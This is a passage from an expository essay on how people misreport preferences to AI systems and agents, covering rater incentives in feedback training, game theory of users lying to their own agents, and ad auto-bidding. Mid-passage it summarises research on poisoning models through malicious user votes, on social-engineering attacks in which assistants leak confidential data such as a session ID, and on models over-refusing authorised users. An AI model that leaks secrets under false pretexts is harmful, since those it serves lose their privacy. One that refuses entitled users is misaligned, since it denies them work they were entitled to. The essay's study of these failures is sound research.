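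Payments can also reward careful work. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan model raters who choose how much effort to make and whether to be truthful. A rater who clicks at random to finish sooner spoils the data even though she has no wish to influence the model.

Hao and Duan propose a scheme that involves no payments. Each rater states the probability that one answer is better than the other. Customers then try the model, which shows which answer they prefer. The system reduces each rater's weight according to her squared error. A rater who believes the probability is 70% has an expected error of 0.21 if she says so and 0.30 if she says 100%, so she expects to keep the most weight by being honest. Over many rounds, the weighted forecast does about as well on average as the best single rater. Hao and Duan proved that neither a plain average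 nor a median guarantees this.

The median fails in their setting because each rater wants the system to use her own report. She therefore tries to guess where the median will fall, and everyone may end up reporting the same arbitrary number. The raters in the formality example had no reason to do this because they cared about the outcome. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that real raters care about what the final model does. If so, weighting by accuracy also has a weakness, because a rater could gain influence through accurate forecasts and then use it by lying near the end.

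Weighting raters by accuracy also requires a right answer to compare their ratings with. Customers can show which of two summaries most of them prefer, but a rater who disagrees with most people about values has not made an error. If she expects 70% of customers to disagree with her, she keeps her weight by predicting their choice, and the system learns nothing about her own preference. Hao and Duan tested the scheme only on randomly generated preferences.

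Anonymous users are even harder to assess, because a company can't easily give them contracts or test questions. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes showing them answers from a stronger and a weaker model, and treating a preference for the stronger one as a sign that their ratings are good. A user who honestly likes the weaker model's style would lose influence.

### Evidence from real feedback

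The evidence that real raters are inconsistent is stronger than the evidence that they are strategic. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that people often rate answers without a settled opinion. Removing the most inconsistent raters from existing data changed the majority's judgement of what was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Such a filter would do little against strategic raters, because someone who consistently gives false ratings can look more consistent than an honest person who is unsure.

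Even honest and consistent raters may not represent society. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a model trained on the pooled judgements of an unrepresentative group of contractors does not optimise society's preferences.

Ordinary users can also influence a model if its developer trains later versions on their upvotes and downvotes. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether one user could exploit this to spread falsehoods, using simulated feedback and two small open models rather than a live product. Votes for false statements made a model much more likely to pick those statements in multiple-choice tests and hardly changed its general abilities. The number of malicious votes mattered more than their share of the total, so other users' honest votes did little to cancel them.

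The effect was weaker when the model answered in its own words. In one preliminary test, malicious votes made up half the training data, but the planted falsehoods appeared in only 16% of answers. Commercial systems may also have safeguards that these tests lacked. A rule that gave each user one vote, as a median does, would limit what one person could do with hundreds of votes, though that person could get around it by opening more accounts.

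### An assistant for a whole team

Raters shape a model before other people use it, whereas colleagues who share an assistant make competing requests while it works. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested 26 models in this situation with a benchmark called Muses-Bench. They give each user $i$ a payoff $U_i$, a level of authority and some private information. The assistant should choose the action $a$ that maximises

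$$\sum_i w_i\,U_i(a)$$

among the actions that the rules allow. The weights $w_i$ set people's priority, and the rules say whose instructions come first and who may see what.

In one test, simulated colleagues send instructions that may conflict, and the assistant should follow whoever has more authority. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest at selecting the right instructions, with 97.3 out of 100. Nearly all the models carried out instructions less accurately when they conflicted. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 86% to 62%, and GPT-5.6 Sol from 94.2% to 86.8%.

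Conflict probably explains only part of this. Yang and colleagues took the cases with conflicts and gave four models only the highest-ranking users' requests. Two models improved, one barely changed and one did worse, so some of these requests seem to have been harder even without the conflict.

In a second test, the assistant guards something confidential, such as a salary database, and has a list of the people who may see it. Some users falsely claim to have permission, while others apply pressure or play a role. These tactics made relatively little difference compared with conversations without them. Long conversations were a bigger problem. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. In one conversation, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused an unauthorised request, then revealed a secret session ID after the user invented a pretext.

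Some models protected secrets by withholding them from people who were entitled to see them. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for privacy but only 60.4 for serving authorised users, while GLM-5.3 scored 98.1 and 92.9. All four models in a follow-up test served authorised users better when nobody else was in the conversation, and GPT-5.2 improved by 39 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that the presence of attackers makes assistants refuse too much. Honest colleagues are then worse off because of other people's false claims, like the teachers whose students posed as teachers.

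A language model can also keep secrets better when honest users are present. GPT-5.2 leaked nothing when authorised users were present, but leaked in 32% of conversations when alone with an unauthorised user.

Job titles can mislead an assistant as well. Yang and colleagues gave the most authority to the person with the most junior title, and told the assistant that authority came from owning the task. Three of the four models they tested were almost unaffected, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell by 6.7 points. That model seems to have given some weight to seniority, which a colleague with an inflated title could exploit. Yang and colleagues recommend checking authorisation outside the language model, which would remove much of the reason to lie about it.

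No one else can check how much someone minds meeting on a Friday. Muses-Bench avoids this problem by fixing the payoffs, weights and rules in advance. Yang and colleagues say that the benchmark tests whether assistants comply with explicit rules, and they leave the general problem of combining people's preferences to future work.

In the scheduling test, most models found a suitable time more often when the simulated users gave their full availability at the start. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 85.2% of these cases, compared with 75.0% when users held some of it back. Sharing full availability therefore helps the group, though it may not help every member.

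Suppose a Friday meeting is worth 2 to Cara and 3 to each of her two colleagues, while a Monday meeting is worth 3 to her and 1 to each of them. Friday has the higher total, 8 to 5. If Cara falsely says she is busy on Friday, the assistant will book Monday. She gains 1 and her colleagues lose 4 between them, but a test that checks only the constraints people state would count the meeting as a success.

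## Rival firms that each misinform their own agent

Cara gained by misleading the scheduling assistant because it had to weigh her wishes against her colleagues'. Giving each person a separate assistant removes that trade-off, but a person can still gain by lying to her own assistant if the assistants compete with one another.

### The game between users

Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, studied people who use learning programs to play against each other on their behalf. Each user moves only once, by telling her agent a number, such as her production costs, which Kolumbus and Nisan call her declaration. The agents then play the same game against each other for many rounds, and each sees what the others did in earlier rounds.

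An agent maximises the payoff that its user's declaration implies, but the user receives the payoff that her true number implies. If user $i$'s true number is $s_i$ and the users declare $p_1,\dots,p_n$, her average payoff over $T$ rounds is

$$U_i(s_i,p_1,\dots,p_n)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_i(s_i,a^t),$$

where $a^t$ lists all the agents' actions in round $t$. The declarations affect her payoff only through those actions. Kolumbus and Nisan call this contest between users the *user-agent meta-game*. It is *manipulation-free* if honest declarations by everyone form a Nash equilibrium.

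The agents in their analysis are *regret-minimising*. An agent's regret is the amount by which the best single action, repeated in every round, would have beaten what the agent actually did:

$$R_i^T=\max_a\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u_i(a,a_{-i}^t)-u_i(a_i^t,a_{-i}^t)\big].$$

Here $a_{-i}^t$ stands for the other agents' actions. A regret-minimising agent's average regret per round falls towards zero. One common method, multiplicative weights, keeps a weight for each action and raises the weights of actions that would have done well in the last round. It then picks each action with probability proportional to its weight. Such an agent does not reason about its rivals and never gives anything up now to punish or reward them later.

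These agents may keep changing their behaviour for ever. But in some games, only one long-run pattern of play leaves every agent without regret, and that pattern is the game's only Nash equilibrium. In these games, the agents' average behaviour approaches the equilibrium whichever regret-minimising methods they use. In one simulation of 50,000 rounds, an agent whose equilibrium strategy was to play one action 40% of the time played it 40.5% of the time, although its probabilities never settled. Kolumbus and Nisan proved that in every other game, some regret-minimising agents have averages that never settle. The researchers therefore concentrate on games with a single such pattern, where a user can predict the effect of any declaration.

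### Two firms that choose quantities

Suppose two firms make the same product. If they produce quantities $q_1$ and $q_2$, the price is $1-q_1-q_2$. Each unit costs either firm 1/2 to make, but firm $i$ can declare any cost $x_i$ between 0 and 1 to its own agent.

Firm 1's agent maximises $q_1(1-q_1-q_2-x_1)$. Its best response to the other agent's output is

$$q_1=\frac{1-x_1-q_2}{2},$$

and the same formula holds for firm 2 with the labels swapped. Solving the two equations together gives

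$$q_1=\frac{1-2x_1+x_2}{3},\qquad \text{price}=\frac{1+x_1+x_2}{3}.$$

To find the best declaration, multiply firm 1's output by the price minus its true cost $c_1$. Its true profit is

$$\frac{(1-2x_1+x_2)(1+x_1+x_2-3c_1)}{9}.$$

This is highest where its slope in $x_1$ is zero, that is, where $6c_1-1-x_2-4x_1=0$. Each firm's best declaration is therefore

$$x_i=\frac{6c_i-1-x_j}{4}.$$

With a true cost of 1/2, the rule becomes $x_1=(2-x_2)/4$. Against an honest rival, firm 1 should declare 3/8. If both firms follow the rule, $x=(2-x)/4$, so both declare 2/5.

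| Declared costs | Outputs | Price | True profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/6 and 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/36 and 1/36 |
| 3/8 and 1/2 | 1/4 and 1/8 | 5/8 | 1/32 and 1/64 |
| 2/5 and 2/5 | 1/5 and 1/5 | 3/5 | 1/50 and 1/50 |

On a scale where 100 is the profit each firm earns when both are honest (1/36), a lone liar earns 112.5 and its honest rival 56. If both lie, each earns 72. Neither then gains by returning to honesty, because an honest firm earns only 64 against a rival that declares 2/5. Kolumbus and Nisan compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

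Buyers gain more from the lies than the firms lose. The buyers' benefit, measured as the most they would have paid minus what they do pay, rises from 200 to 288 on the same scale, while the firms' combined profit falls from 200 to 144.

### Unequal costs and larger markets

Under the declaration rule, firm 1 understates its cost ($x_1 < c_1$) whenever $1+x_2-2c_1$ is positive, which is exactly when its agent would produce anything if told the true cost. Kolumbus and Nisan proved that this market is manipulation-free only if at least one firm would produce nothing when both are honest, or if neither firm has any costs. Firms without costs are honest only because the model doesn't allow them to declare a negative cost.

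If the firms' costs differ, the lower-cost firm may gain even when both lie. In the table, firm 1's true cost is always 1/2, and profits are on the same scale as before.

| Firm 2's true cost | Equilibrium declarations | Profits if both are honest | Profits in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 and 0.4 | 100 and 100 | 72 and 72 |
| 0.625 | 0.35 and 0.6 | 156 and 25 | 162 and 4.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 and 0.7 | 196 and 4 | 216 and 0 |

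When firm 2's cost is 0.7, firm 1 understates its own cost just enough to drive firm 2 out of the market, an outcome Kolumbus and Nisan describe. When firm 2's cost is 0.625, both firms stay in the market, and firm 1 still earns more than it would if both were honest. This contradicts Kolumbus and Nisan's statement that both firms lose whenever both keep producing, although the statement is true when the firms' costs are close.

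Kolumbus and Nisan expect similar results with more than two firms, though they have not verified this formally. If $n$ firms all have a true cost of 1/2, the same steps show that mutual lying multiplies their honest profits by

$$\frac{n(n+1)^2}{(n^2+1)^2}.$$

This is 72% for two firms, 48% for three and 12% for ten. The temptation to lie also grows with the number of firms. If only one firm in ten lies, it about triples its profit.

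### Games where both liars gain, or neither does

In other games, misreporting leaves both users better off. Kolumbus and Nisan give an example in which one agent chooses a row and the other a column. Each cell shows the row user's payoff, then the column user's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 3 | 3, 4 |
| Bottom | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |

The row user does better with bottom than with top whatever the other agent plays, so bottom is her *dominant* strategy. If both users are honest, her agent always plays bottom, the column agent learns to play left, and each user gets 2.

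Suppose the row user tells her agent that the top-left cell is worth 5 to her instead of 1. Under the declared payoffs, top is now better against left, and bottom is better against right. In the only equilibrium of the declared game, her agent plays top half the time and the column agent plays left a quarter of the time. Her true average payoff rises to 3, and the column user, who told the truth, also gains, averaging 2.5.

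The column user can then gain by lying too. If she declares 101 for the top-left cell and he declares 3.99 for it instead of 3, her agent plays top and his plays right, each about 99% of the time. The users' true average payoffs are then about 2.99 and 3.96. Each user can always gain a little more by exaggerating further, so no pair of declarations is exactly an equilibrium. As they do, their payoffs approach 3 and 4.

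A player may have reason to misinform her agent even when she has a dominant strategy, one that is best for her whatever anyone else does. In the 2022 version of their paper, Kolumbus and Nisan considered what such a player could get by committing to an action before the other player chose. If that outcome differs from the honest equilibrium, she gains by misreporting, provided she has enough freedom in what she declares. She can tell her agent that the action she would like to commit to is dominant. In the example, her agent would then always play top, and the column agent, if told the truth, would answer with right, which gives the users 3 and 4.

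Lying achieves less when the users' interests are opposed, as in this variant of matching pennies:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Bottom | −1, 3 | 1, −1 |

If both users are honest, their agents mix their actions, and the row user averages 1/5 and the column user 1/3. If the row user alone lies, declaring her 2 as a 1, the column agent plays left half the time instead of 40% of the time, and her average rises to 1/3. If the column user alone declares his 3 as a 1, his average rises to 2/5. If both tell these lies, they average 1/4 and 1/2, which is better for both than honesty, but each would then want to change their declaration. In equilibrium, she declares 3 and he declares 1/3, and they average 1/5 and 1/3 again.

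Kolumbus and Nisan proved that in every two-by-two game of this type, users earn the same in equilibrium as they would if both were honest, as long as they have enough freedom in their declarations. If $p$ is how often the agents play top and $q$ how often they play left, the row user's payoff is $\alpha pq+\beta p+\gamma q+\delta$. When both users are honest, $q$ settles where a change in $p$ no longer affects her payoff. In the equilibrium of lies, $p$ settles where a change in $q$ no longer affects her payoff. She gets $\delta-\beta\gamma/\alpha$ in both cases, and the same argument works for the column user. Honesty is an equilibrium only if swapping the players would leave the agents' equilibrium unchanged, as in ordinary matching pennies. Kolumbus and Nisan found elsewhere that some auctions also give users a reason to mislead their agents.

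### A lie as a commitment

A firm that lies about its costs makes its agent produce too much. If the rival kept its output at 1/6, a firm that raised its own from 1/6 to 1/4 would earn 75 instead of 100. But the rival's agent learns that its best response to the higher output is to cut back to 1/8. This raises the price, and the lying firm earns 112.5.

Game theorists call this *commitment*, which means binding oneself in advance to a course of action so that others adapt to it. The firm would like to promise to produce 1/4 whatever happens. An agent that knew the true cost would break that promise, because once the rival had cut back to 1/8, the firm's best output would be 3/16. An agent that believes the cost is 3/8 keeps producing 1/4.

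Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, shows why a loyal agent isn't enough to make honesty optimal. The paper's theorem holds the other agents' behaviour fixed. Under that assumption, the most a person can gain by misreporting to her own agent is the difference between the result of her honest report and the best result any report could have produced. With a loyal agent that difference is zero, so honesty is optimal. If the rival's output were fixed at 1/6, the firm would gain nothing by lying.

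The airline had to overhear the traveller's report before it could raise her fare. In the quantity game, the rival's agent sees only the output that results from the declaration, not the declaration itself.

This lie still works after the rival discovers it, unlike a bluff in poker. A rival that learns the firm's true cost should still produce 1/8, because the firm's agent will still produce 1/4. The lie fails if the firm's own agent discovers it, for example by reading the company's accounts. If both agents corrected their users' figures, both firms would earn 100 instead of 72. But if only one firm switched to such an agent, it would earn 56 against a rival that declared 3/8. Each firm therefore prefers an agent that believes what it is told.

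Economists studied the same incentives among people long before learning agents existed. Thomas Schelling recognised the strategic value of commitment in 1960, and in 1985 John Vickers applied it to owners who delegate decisions to managers. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, calculated the incentives that such owners would choose. Each owner cares only about profit but pays her manager for a mixture of profit and sales revenue, with weights $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$. If $P$ is the price, the manager maximises

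$$\alpha(P-c)q+(1-\alpha)Pq=(P-\alpha c)q.$$

The manager acts as if each unit cost $\alpha c$. Fershtman and Judd's formula for the best $\alpha$ is the declaration rule above, with $\alpha c$ in place of $x$. In the example, both owners would put a weight of 4/5 on profit and 1/5 on sales, and they would earn the same 72 as the two liars.

The best distortion depends on how the rival reacts. When firms sell similar but not identical products and compete by setting prices, a firm that charges more encourages its rival to do the same. Fershtman and Judd found that owners would then pay their managers to keep sales low. In *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, Sklivas (1987) likewise found that delegation brings quantity competition closer to perfect competition, and price competition closer to collusion.

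Suppose two firms have no production costs, and each sells a quantity equal to 1 minus its own price plus half its rival's price. If both firms tell their agents the truth, each charges 2/3 and earns about 0.444. If the agents reach the equilibrium for the costs the firms declare, each firm does best to tell its agent that a unit costs 1/11. Both then charge 8/11 and earn about 0.463. In this market, each firm gains from the other's lie, and the higher prices leave buyers worse off.

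### Telling the truth to a cleverer agent

The agents in these models are short-sighted. A cleverer agent could work out that producing more will make its rival produce less. A firm could then tell its agent the true cost of 1/2, and the agent would choose to act as if the cost were 3/8. Against a short-sighted agent with an honest user, the firm would earn 112.5 without lying.

But the rival's user can respond. The clever agent follows the declaration rule, so it adapts to whatever cost the simple agent acts on. If the rival's user now declares a cost of 1/3, the clever agent does best to behave as if its own cost were 5/12. It produces 1/6 and earns 50 for its firm, while the simple agent produces 1/4 and earns 75. The clever agent's firm still has no reason to lie to it, because the agent already responds as well as it can. But the firm would have earned 72 by keeping a simple agent and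 lying to it.

If both firms use clever agents, both users have a reason to lie again. Let $y_1$ and $y_2$ be the costs they report. Each agent applies the declaration rule with $y_i$ in place of the true cost, so the agents settle on

$$x_i=\frac{8y_i-2y_j-1}{5}.$$

Substituting this into the earlier formulas gives

$$q_1=\frac{2-6y_1+4y_2}{5},\qquad \text{price}=\frac{1+2y_1+2y_2}{5}.$$

Firm 1's true profit is again its output times the price minus $c_1$, and it is highest when

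$$y_1=\frac{15c_1-1-2y_2}{12}.$$

If both firms tell their clever agents the truth, the agents play the declaration game for them and each firm earns 72 (in units of 1/3600). But if firm 2 is honest, firm 1 does better by reporting 11/24, which earns it 1/48, or 75 units. When both firms lie, they report 13/28 and earn 3/196 each, or about 55 units. The lies are smaller than before, but the firms end up worse off.

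Still cleverer agents could play this new game for their users, who would then have a reason to lie to them. With honest users and simple agents, the margin of price over true cost equals each firm's output. The margin falls to half of each firm's output when users lie to simple agents, to a third when they lie to clever ones, and to a quarter after one more level. Profits fall from 100 to 72, 55 and 44, and approach zero as the levels increase. At every level, an agent responds as well as it can to the rival agent's behaviour, but its user can still change that behaviour.

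A firm could safely be honest if its agent publicly fixed its output at 1/4 before the rival declared anything. The rival's best response would then be to produce 1/8. But only one firm can move first, and both would want to.

Cleverer agents might also learn to cooperate. If each produced 1/8 for as long as the other did, both firms would earn 112.5. Repeated games allow many such arrangements, which divide the profit differently. A user might then lie to influence which one the agents reach, but the quantity model doesn't predict which lie would help.

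### Lying to an agent or giving it another goal

An owner who pays her manager for sales changes what he tries to do without deceiving him. A firm that gives its agent a false cost changes the agent's behaviour in the same way, but also leaves it with a false belief. At the equilibrium where both firms declare 2/5, each agent calculates that its firm is earning twice its real profit, so it would give bad advice on whether to build another factory. The manager with a sales bonus would produce the same amount and could still keep accurate accounts.

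An assistant could allow for this by accepting instructions about how to act separately from facts about its user. "Act as if each unit cost 0.4" is not a misreport if the assistant understands it as an instruction. If the assistant treats everything a user enters as evidence of her preferences, she has to lie to get the same result. Two firms that openly gave their agents this instruction would still be rivals, and would still earn 72 each.

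An agent's goals can sometimes be changed openly without harming the other side. In 2017 Tobias Baumann proposed *surrogate goals*, which give an agent something harmless to protect so that threats target that instead. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) describes a version in which the agent cares as much about the surrogate as about what its principal values.

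Suppose an attacker threatens to delete a company's files, which would cost the company 50, unless its agent pays 10. If the agent pays nine times in ten and the attacker otherwise carries out the threat, the company loses an average of 9 in payments and 5 in deleted files. The company could give its agent the surrogate goal of protecting a worthless file as strongly as the real ones. If the attacker threatens that file instead, the agent pays as often and the attacker earns as much as before, but the company loses only the 9 in payments.

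A surrogate goal works only if the attacker believes that the agent really has it. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* contrasts the approach with committing an agent never to give in to threats, a commitment that harms the other party. Surrogate goals also don't require anyone to judge which side has the stronger bargaining position.

Surrogate goals are a special case of *safe Pareto improvements*, which Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced for people who delegate a game to representatives. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) defines these as changes to the players' strategies that leave everyone at least as well off as before, whatever the original strategies were. Oesterheld and Conitzer focused on changes that give the representatives different payoffs to maximise. A firm that declares a false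 cost also changes its representative's payoffs, but it gains by reducing its honest rival's profit from 100 to 56, so its lie is not a safe Pareto improvement.

### When rivals can see the instructions

If two firms meet only once and neither can see the other's instructions, a false cost is useless as a commitment. The rival cannot adapt to it, so the firm produces too much and earns 75 instead of 100. A firm has a reason to lie when its rival can see the instruction or learn its effects over many rounds. Fershtman and Judd point out that every owner in their model wants rivals to know her manager's incentives. They also expect managers to learn one another's incentives through repeated play.

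Visible instructions can also refer to each other. In a *program game*, each player submits a program whose action can depend on the other player's program. Both firms could tell their agents to use the true cost if the rival's instruction is identical, and otherwise to act as if the cost were 2/5. A firm that gave a different instruction would earn at most 72 instead of 100, so honesty would be an equilibrium.

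Matching instructions could also support a cartel. If they set the cost each agent acts on at 5/8, each agent would produce 1/8, the price would rise from 2/3 to 3/4, and each firm would earn 112.5. Both firms would be overstating their costs, at the buyers' expense. Fershtman and Judd note that it could be illegal to reward a manager for raising a competitor's profits, because this so clearly helps firms collude. Instructions that match a rival's high prices might be open to the same objection.

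A firm may also show its rival one instruction and use another. Suppose it displays a declared cost of 3/8, so the rival produces 1/8, but secretly gives its own agent the true cost. The agent then produces 3/16 and earns about 127, more than the 112.5 it would earn by following the displayed instruction. A rival that foresees this has no reason to believe the display. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies safe Pareto improvements that use commitments others can verify afterwards. In a market that runs for many rounds, outputs provide a similar check, since the rival's agent will see 3/16 instead of 1/4 and raise its own output.

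## Advertisers and their automatic bidders

Online advertisers already compete through software that acts on what they tell it. Websites and search engines auction the space for each advert while the page loads. *Incentive Mechanism Design for ROI-constrained Auto-bidding* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2020) puts the number of auctions at tens of billions a day. Nobody could place that many bids by hand, so an advertiser states a goal and the software turns it into bids.

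An advertiser may set the agent's goal by telling it what a click or a sale is worth to her, how much she can spend in total, or the average cost she will accept for each sale, called a *target cost per acquisition*. *AiAds* (2019) describes how Baidu, a Chinese search company, lets advertisers set one such target instead of a separate bid for every keyword. The agent then estimates what each ad space is worth to the advertiser, based on how likely the viewer is to buy. Many agents multiply all these values by a single factor, which they raise or lower to stay within the advertiser's limits. *Impossibility of No-Regret in Multi-Agent Bidding* (2026) calls this method, *pacing*, a dominant practice.

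Automated bidding in ad auctions is probably the largest working example of people reporting preferences to agents that compete with one another. In *Games with Payments between Learning Agents*, Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos (2024) cite an estimate that the ad auction industry amounts to more than 1% of US GDP, and say that automated bidding has become the main way to take part.

The platform that runs the auction often supplies the agent. It may also predict what each ad space is worth and write the auction rules, as Li and Tang (2022) point out in *Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*. If the agent favoured the platform, advertisers would have an obvious reason to mislead it. But researchers have mostly studied agents that act in their advertisers' interests, and have found that advertisers can have reasons to lie even to these.

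### First-price and second-price auctions

In a *first-price* auction, the highest bidder wins and pays her own bid. In a *second-price* auction, she still wins but pays the second-highest bid.

Suppose an ad space is worth 0.4 to Dan and 0.5 to Eva, and they bid for themselves. In a first-price auction, Dan gains nothing by bidding 0.4, because he would pay exactly what the space is worth to him. He has to bid less and hope to win anyway. In a second-price auction, his bid decides whether he wins but not what he pays. If Eva bids less than 0.4, he wants to win, and a bid of 0.4 wins. If she bids more than 0.4, he would lose money by winning, and a bid of 0.4 loses. Bidding his true value is therefore best whatever Eva does. If he bid 1 and she bid 0.5, he would win, pay 0.5 and lose 0.1.

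### A lie that pays in a second-price auction

Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, found that honesty is less safe when bidders like Dan and Eva tell their values to agents. In their model, the agents meet in the same auction many times and learn by multiplicative weights, so they increasingly favour bids that would have done well in earlier rounds. The agents never bid more than the value their user declared.

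Suppose Eva honestly declares 0.5 and Dan declares 1. Dan's agent soon learns that it always wins by bidding more than 0.5. In the simulation of this case, it paid about 0.27 on average, so Dan made a profit of about 0.13 per auction. If he had told his agent the truth, Eva's agent would have won nearly every time and he would have earned almost nothing.

The price stays low because Eva's agent stops learning. Once Dan's agent always bids more than 0.5, every bid available to Eva's agent earns nothing. Since no bid does better than any other, her agent keeps choosing each one as often as before.

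Eva's agent starts by choosing evenly among bids from 0 to 0.5, which would average 0.25. It wins some of the first few auctions, mostly with higher bids, and this raises its average bid slightly. It then keeps bidding the same way indefinitely and has no regret, because no bid of 0.5 or less would have won.

Dan does even better if he declares more than 1. His agent then makes fewer low bids at the start, Eva's agent learns less, and the price falls towards 0.25. He can still profit if Eva exaggerates too, as long as she declares less than about 0.8, since he pays roughly half of what she declares.

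If Dan declares 10, Eva's agent can win regularly only if she declares more than 10, and she would then pay about 5 for something worth 0.5 to her. The two can therefore get stuck in an equilibrium where the ad space always goes to Dan, who values it less. Their roles are reversed in another equilibrium, and Kolumbus and Nisan saw no natural way to predict which one users would reach.

As with the firms that understated their costs, Dan gains because his lie changes how the rival's agent behaves. But the lie works only if Eva's agent learns too little. Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents*, showed that if the losing agent learns sufficiently faster than the winner, it settles on bidding its full declared value before it runs out of evidence. In earlier work they cite, each bidder's value changed between auctions, no agent always lost,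 and all the agents learned to bid truthfully. Kolumbus and Nisan expect sellers to lose less in real markets, where many advertisers with varying values compete.

### Why Dan should be honest in a first-price auction

In a first-price auction, Dan's agent pays what it bids, so it looks for the lowest bid that still wins. If it tries 0.3, Eva's agent can win with 0.31 and learns to do so. The two agents bid each other up to about 0.5, where Eva's agent can no longer make a profit. If Dan has declared 1, he wins at about 0.5 and loses 0.1 each time.

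In general, the agent whose user declares the higher value wins and pays about what the other user declared. A second-price auction works the same way when people bid honestly for themselves, so neither user can gain by lying to their agent.

Kolumbus and Nisan proved this for two agents with fixed values that bid for one item in small steps. They assumed that the long-run pattern of bids settles down, and their simulations suggest that it does, at least for multiplicative weights. The agents must also be *mean-based*, that is, they almost never choose a bid that has done clearly worse than another so far.

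Low regret alone doesn't ensure that agents bid the price up to the item's value. Suppose the item is worth 1 to both users, and their agents always make matching bids, choosing 0, 0.46, 0.64 and 0.73 equally often. A coin toss decides who wins. Each user earns an average of 0.271, and no fixed bid against this pattern would earn more than 0.27, so neither agent has any regret. Yet the average price is only 0.46 instead of 1.

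*Optimal Type-Dependent Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Autobidding Agents with Budgets* (2025) extends the analysis to auctions with a minimum price and to agents that give less weight to what they pay. If the agent with the higher value gives no weight to the price, the winning bid may never settle.

### Two slots on the same page

First-price auctions lose this advantage when they sell more than one slot. Kolumbus and Nisan studied a page with two slots and two users. The top slot gets twice as many clicks as the bottom one, so it is worth 1 to each user and the bottom slot 0.5. The higher bidder gets the top slot, and each user pays their own bid per click.

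| Declared values | First user earns | Second user earns | Seller's share of the total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 (honest) | 0.52 | 0.52 | 31% |
| as high as possible and 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 11% |

The second row is an equilibrium. The second user's agent nearly always bids zero and gets the bottom slot for free. The first user's agent pays about 0.17 on average for the top slot. Together the users keep 89% of the value the two slots create.

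Each user would prefer to be the one who exaggerates, but if both declare very high values, both lose money. The one who gives way earns slightly less than if both had been honest. These results come from formulas that closely match the simulations, but Kolumbus and Nisan could not prove that the agents must behave this way.

### Misreported budgets

Dan and Eva told their agents what an ad space was worth. *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* (Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth, 2024) considers advertisers who instead report a budget or a target cost, and who want as much value as they can get within that limit. Their agents then bid against one another until they reach an equilibrium. An auction is *auto-bidding incentive compatible* if, in every such equilibrium, an advertiser who reports her true limit does at least as well as she could by reporting any other.

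Second-price auctions fail this test. In one example, two advertisers compete for four ad spaces, and each agent calculates its bids by multiplying all of its advertiser's values by the same number.

| | Space A | Space B | Space C | Space D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the first advertiser | 2.1 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Value to the second advertiser | 1 | 20 | 25 | 100 |

The first advertiser has a budget of 20 and the second has 49. If both are honest, the agents can settle on multiples of 0.7 and 0.91. The first advertiser then wins A and B, which are worth 42.1 to her, for 19.11. The second wins C and D for 35.

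Suppose the first advertiser reports a budget of only 10. The agents can then settle on multiples of 1 and about 0.22. She wins A, B and C, worth 72.1 to her, and pays 10. Her rival gives up C because her agent's bids set the price of C and D at 50, just over his budget.

Alimohammadi and colleagues state that the ad spaces can't be divided in any other way after this lie. But multiples of 0.54 and 1.1 also meet their conditions, and she would then win only A. Their conditions also allow her to win A, B and C after an honest report. Her lie rules out the outcome worth 42.1 but doesn't guarantee a better one.

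First-price auctions fail the test too, if agents can choose a separate bid for each space. Alimohammadi and colleagues showed that with very many small ad spaces, first-price and second-price auctions lead to the same result. Choosing the winner partly at random doesn't necessarily help. They also showed that an auction in which honest bidding is best for anyone who simply wants profit still fails if it always sells the space, treats all bidders alike, and depends only on the ratios between bids.

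They found two ways to make honesty optimal. One is a first-price auction in which each agent must bid a single multiple of its advertiser's values. If an advertiser reports a higher budget, all the agents can still afford their old multiples, and the equilibrium uses the highest multiples they can afford. Prices therefore can't fall, which means no other advertiser can take ad spaces from her. But a single multiple isn't the best way to bid in a first-price auction. Advertisers might also get around the single-multiple rule, for example by splitting a campaign into several with different limits.

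Honesty is also optimal if two advertisers' values are similar enough. To check this, the ad spaces can be ranked by the ratio of the first advertiser's value to the second's, from lowest to highest. The values are similar enough if, along this ranking, the second advertiser's values never fall and the ratio rises at a constant or slowing rate. The example breaks this condition because the second advertiser's values fall from 100 to 1. Alimohammadi and colleagues conclude that advertisers have less reason to lie when they compete hard for every ad space.

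### Misreported cost targets

Advertisers can also have reason to misreport their cost targets. Li and Tang found that an advertiser in a second-price auction can sometimes win more by reporting a stricter target than her true one, while first-price auctions largely avoid this problem when agents use pacing. In 2021 Google moved part of AdSense, its advertising service for website owners, to first-price auctions, but it did not change the auctions for search and shopping adverts. Li and Tang suggest their results may help explain this.

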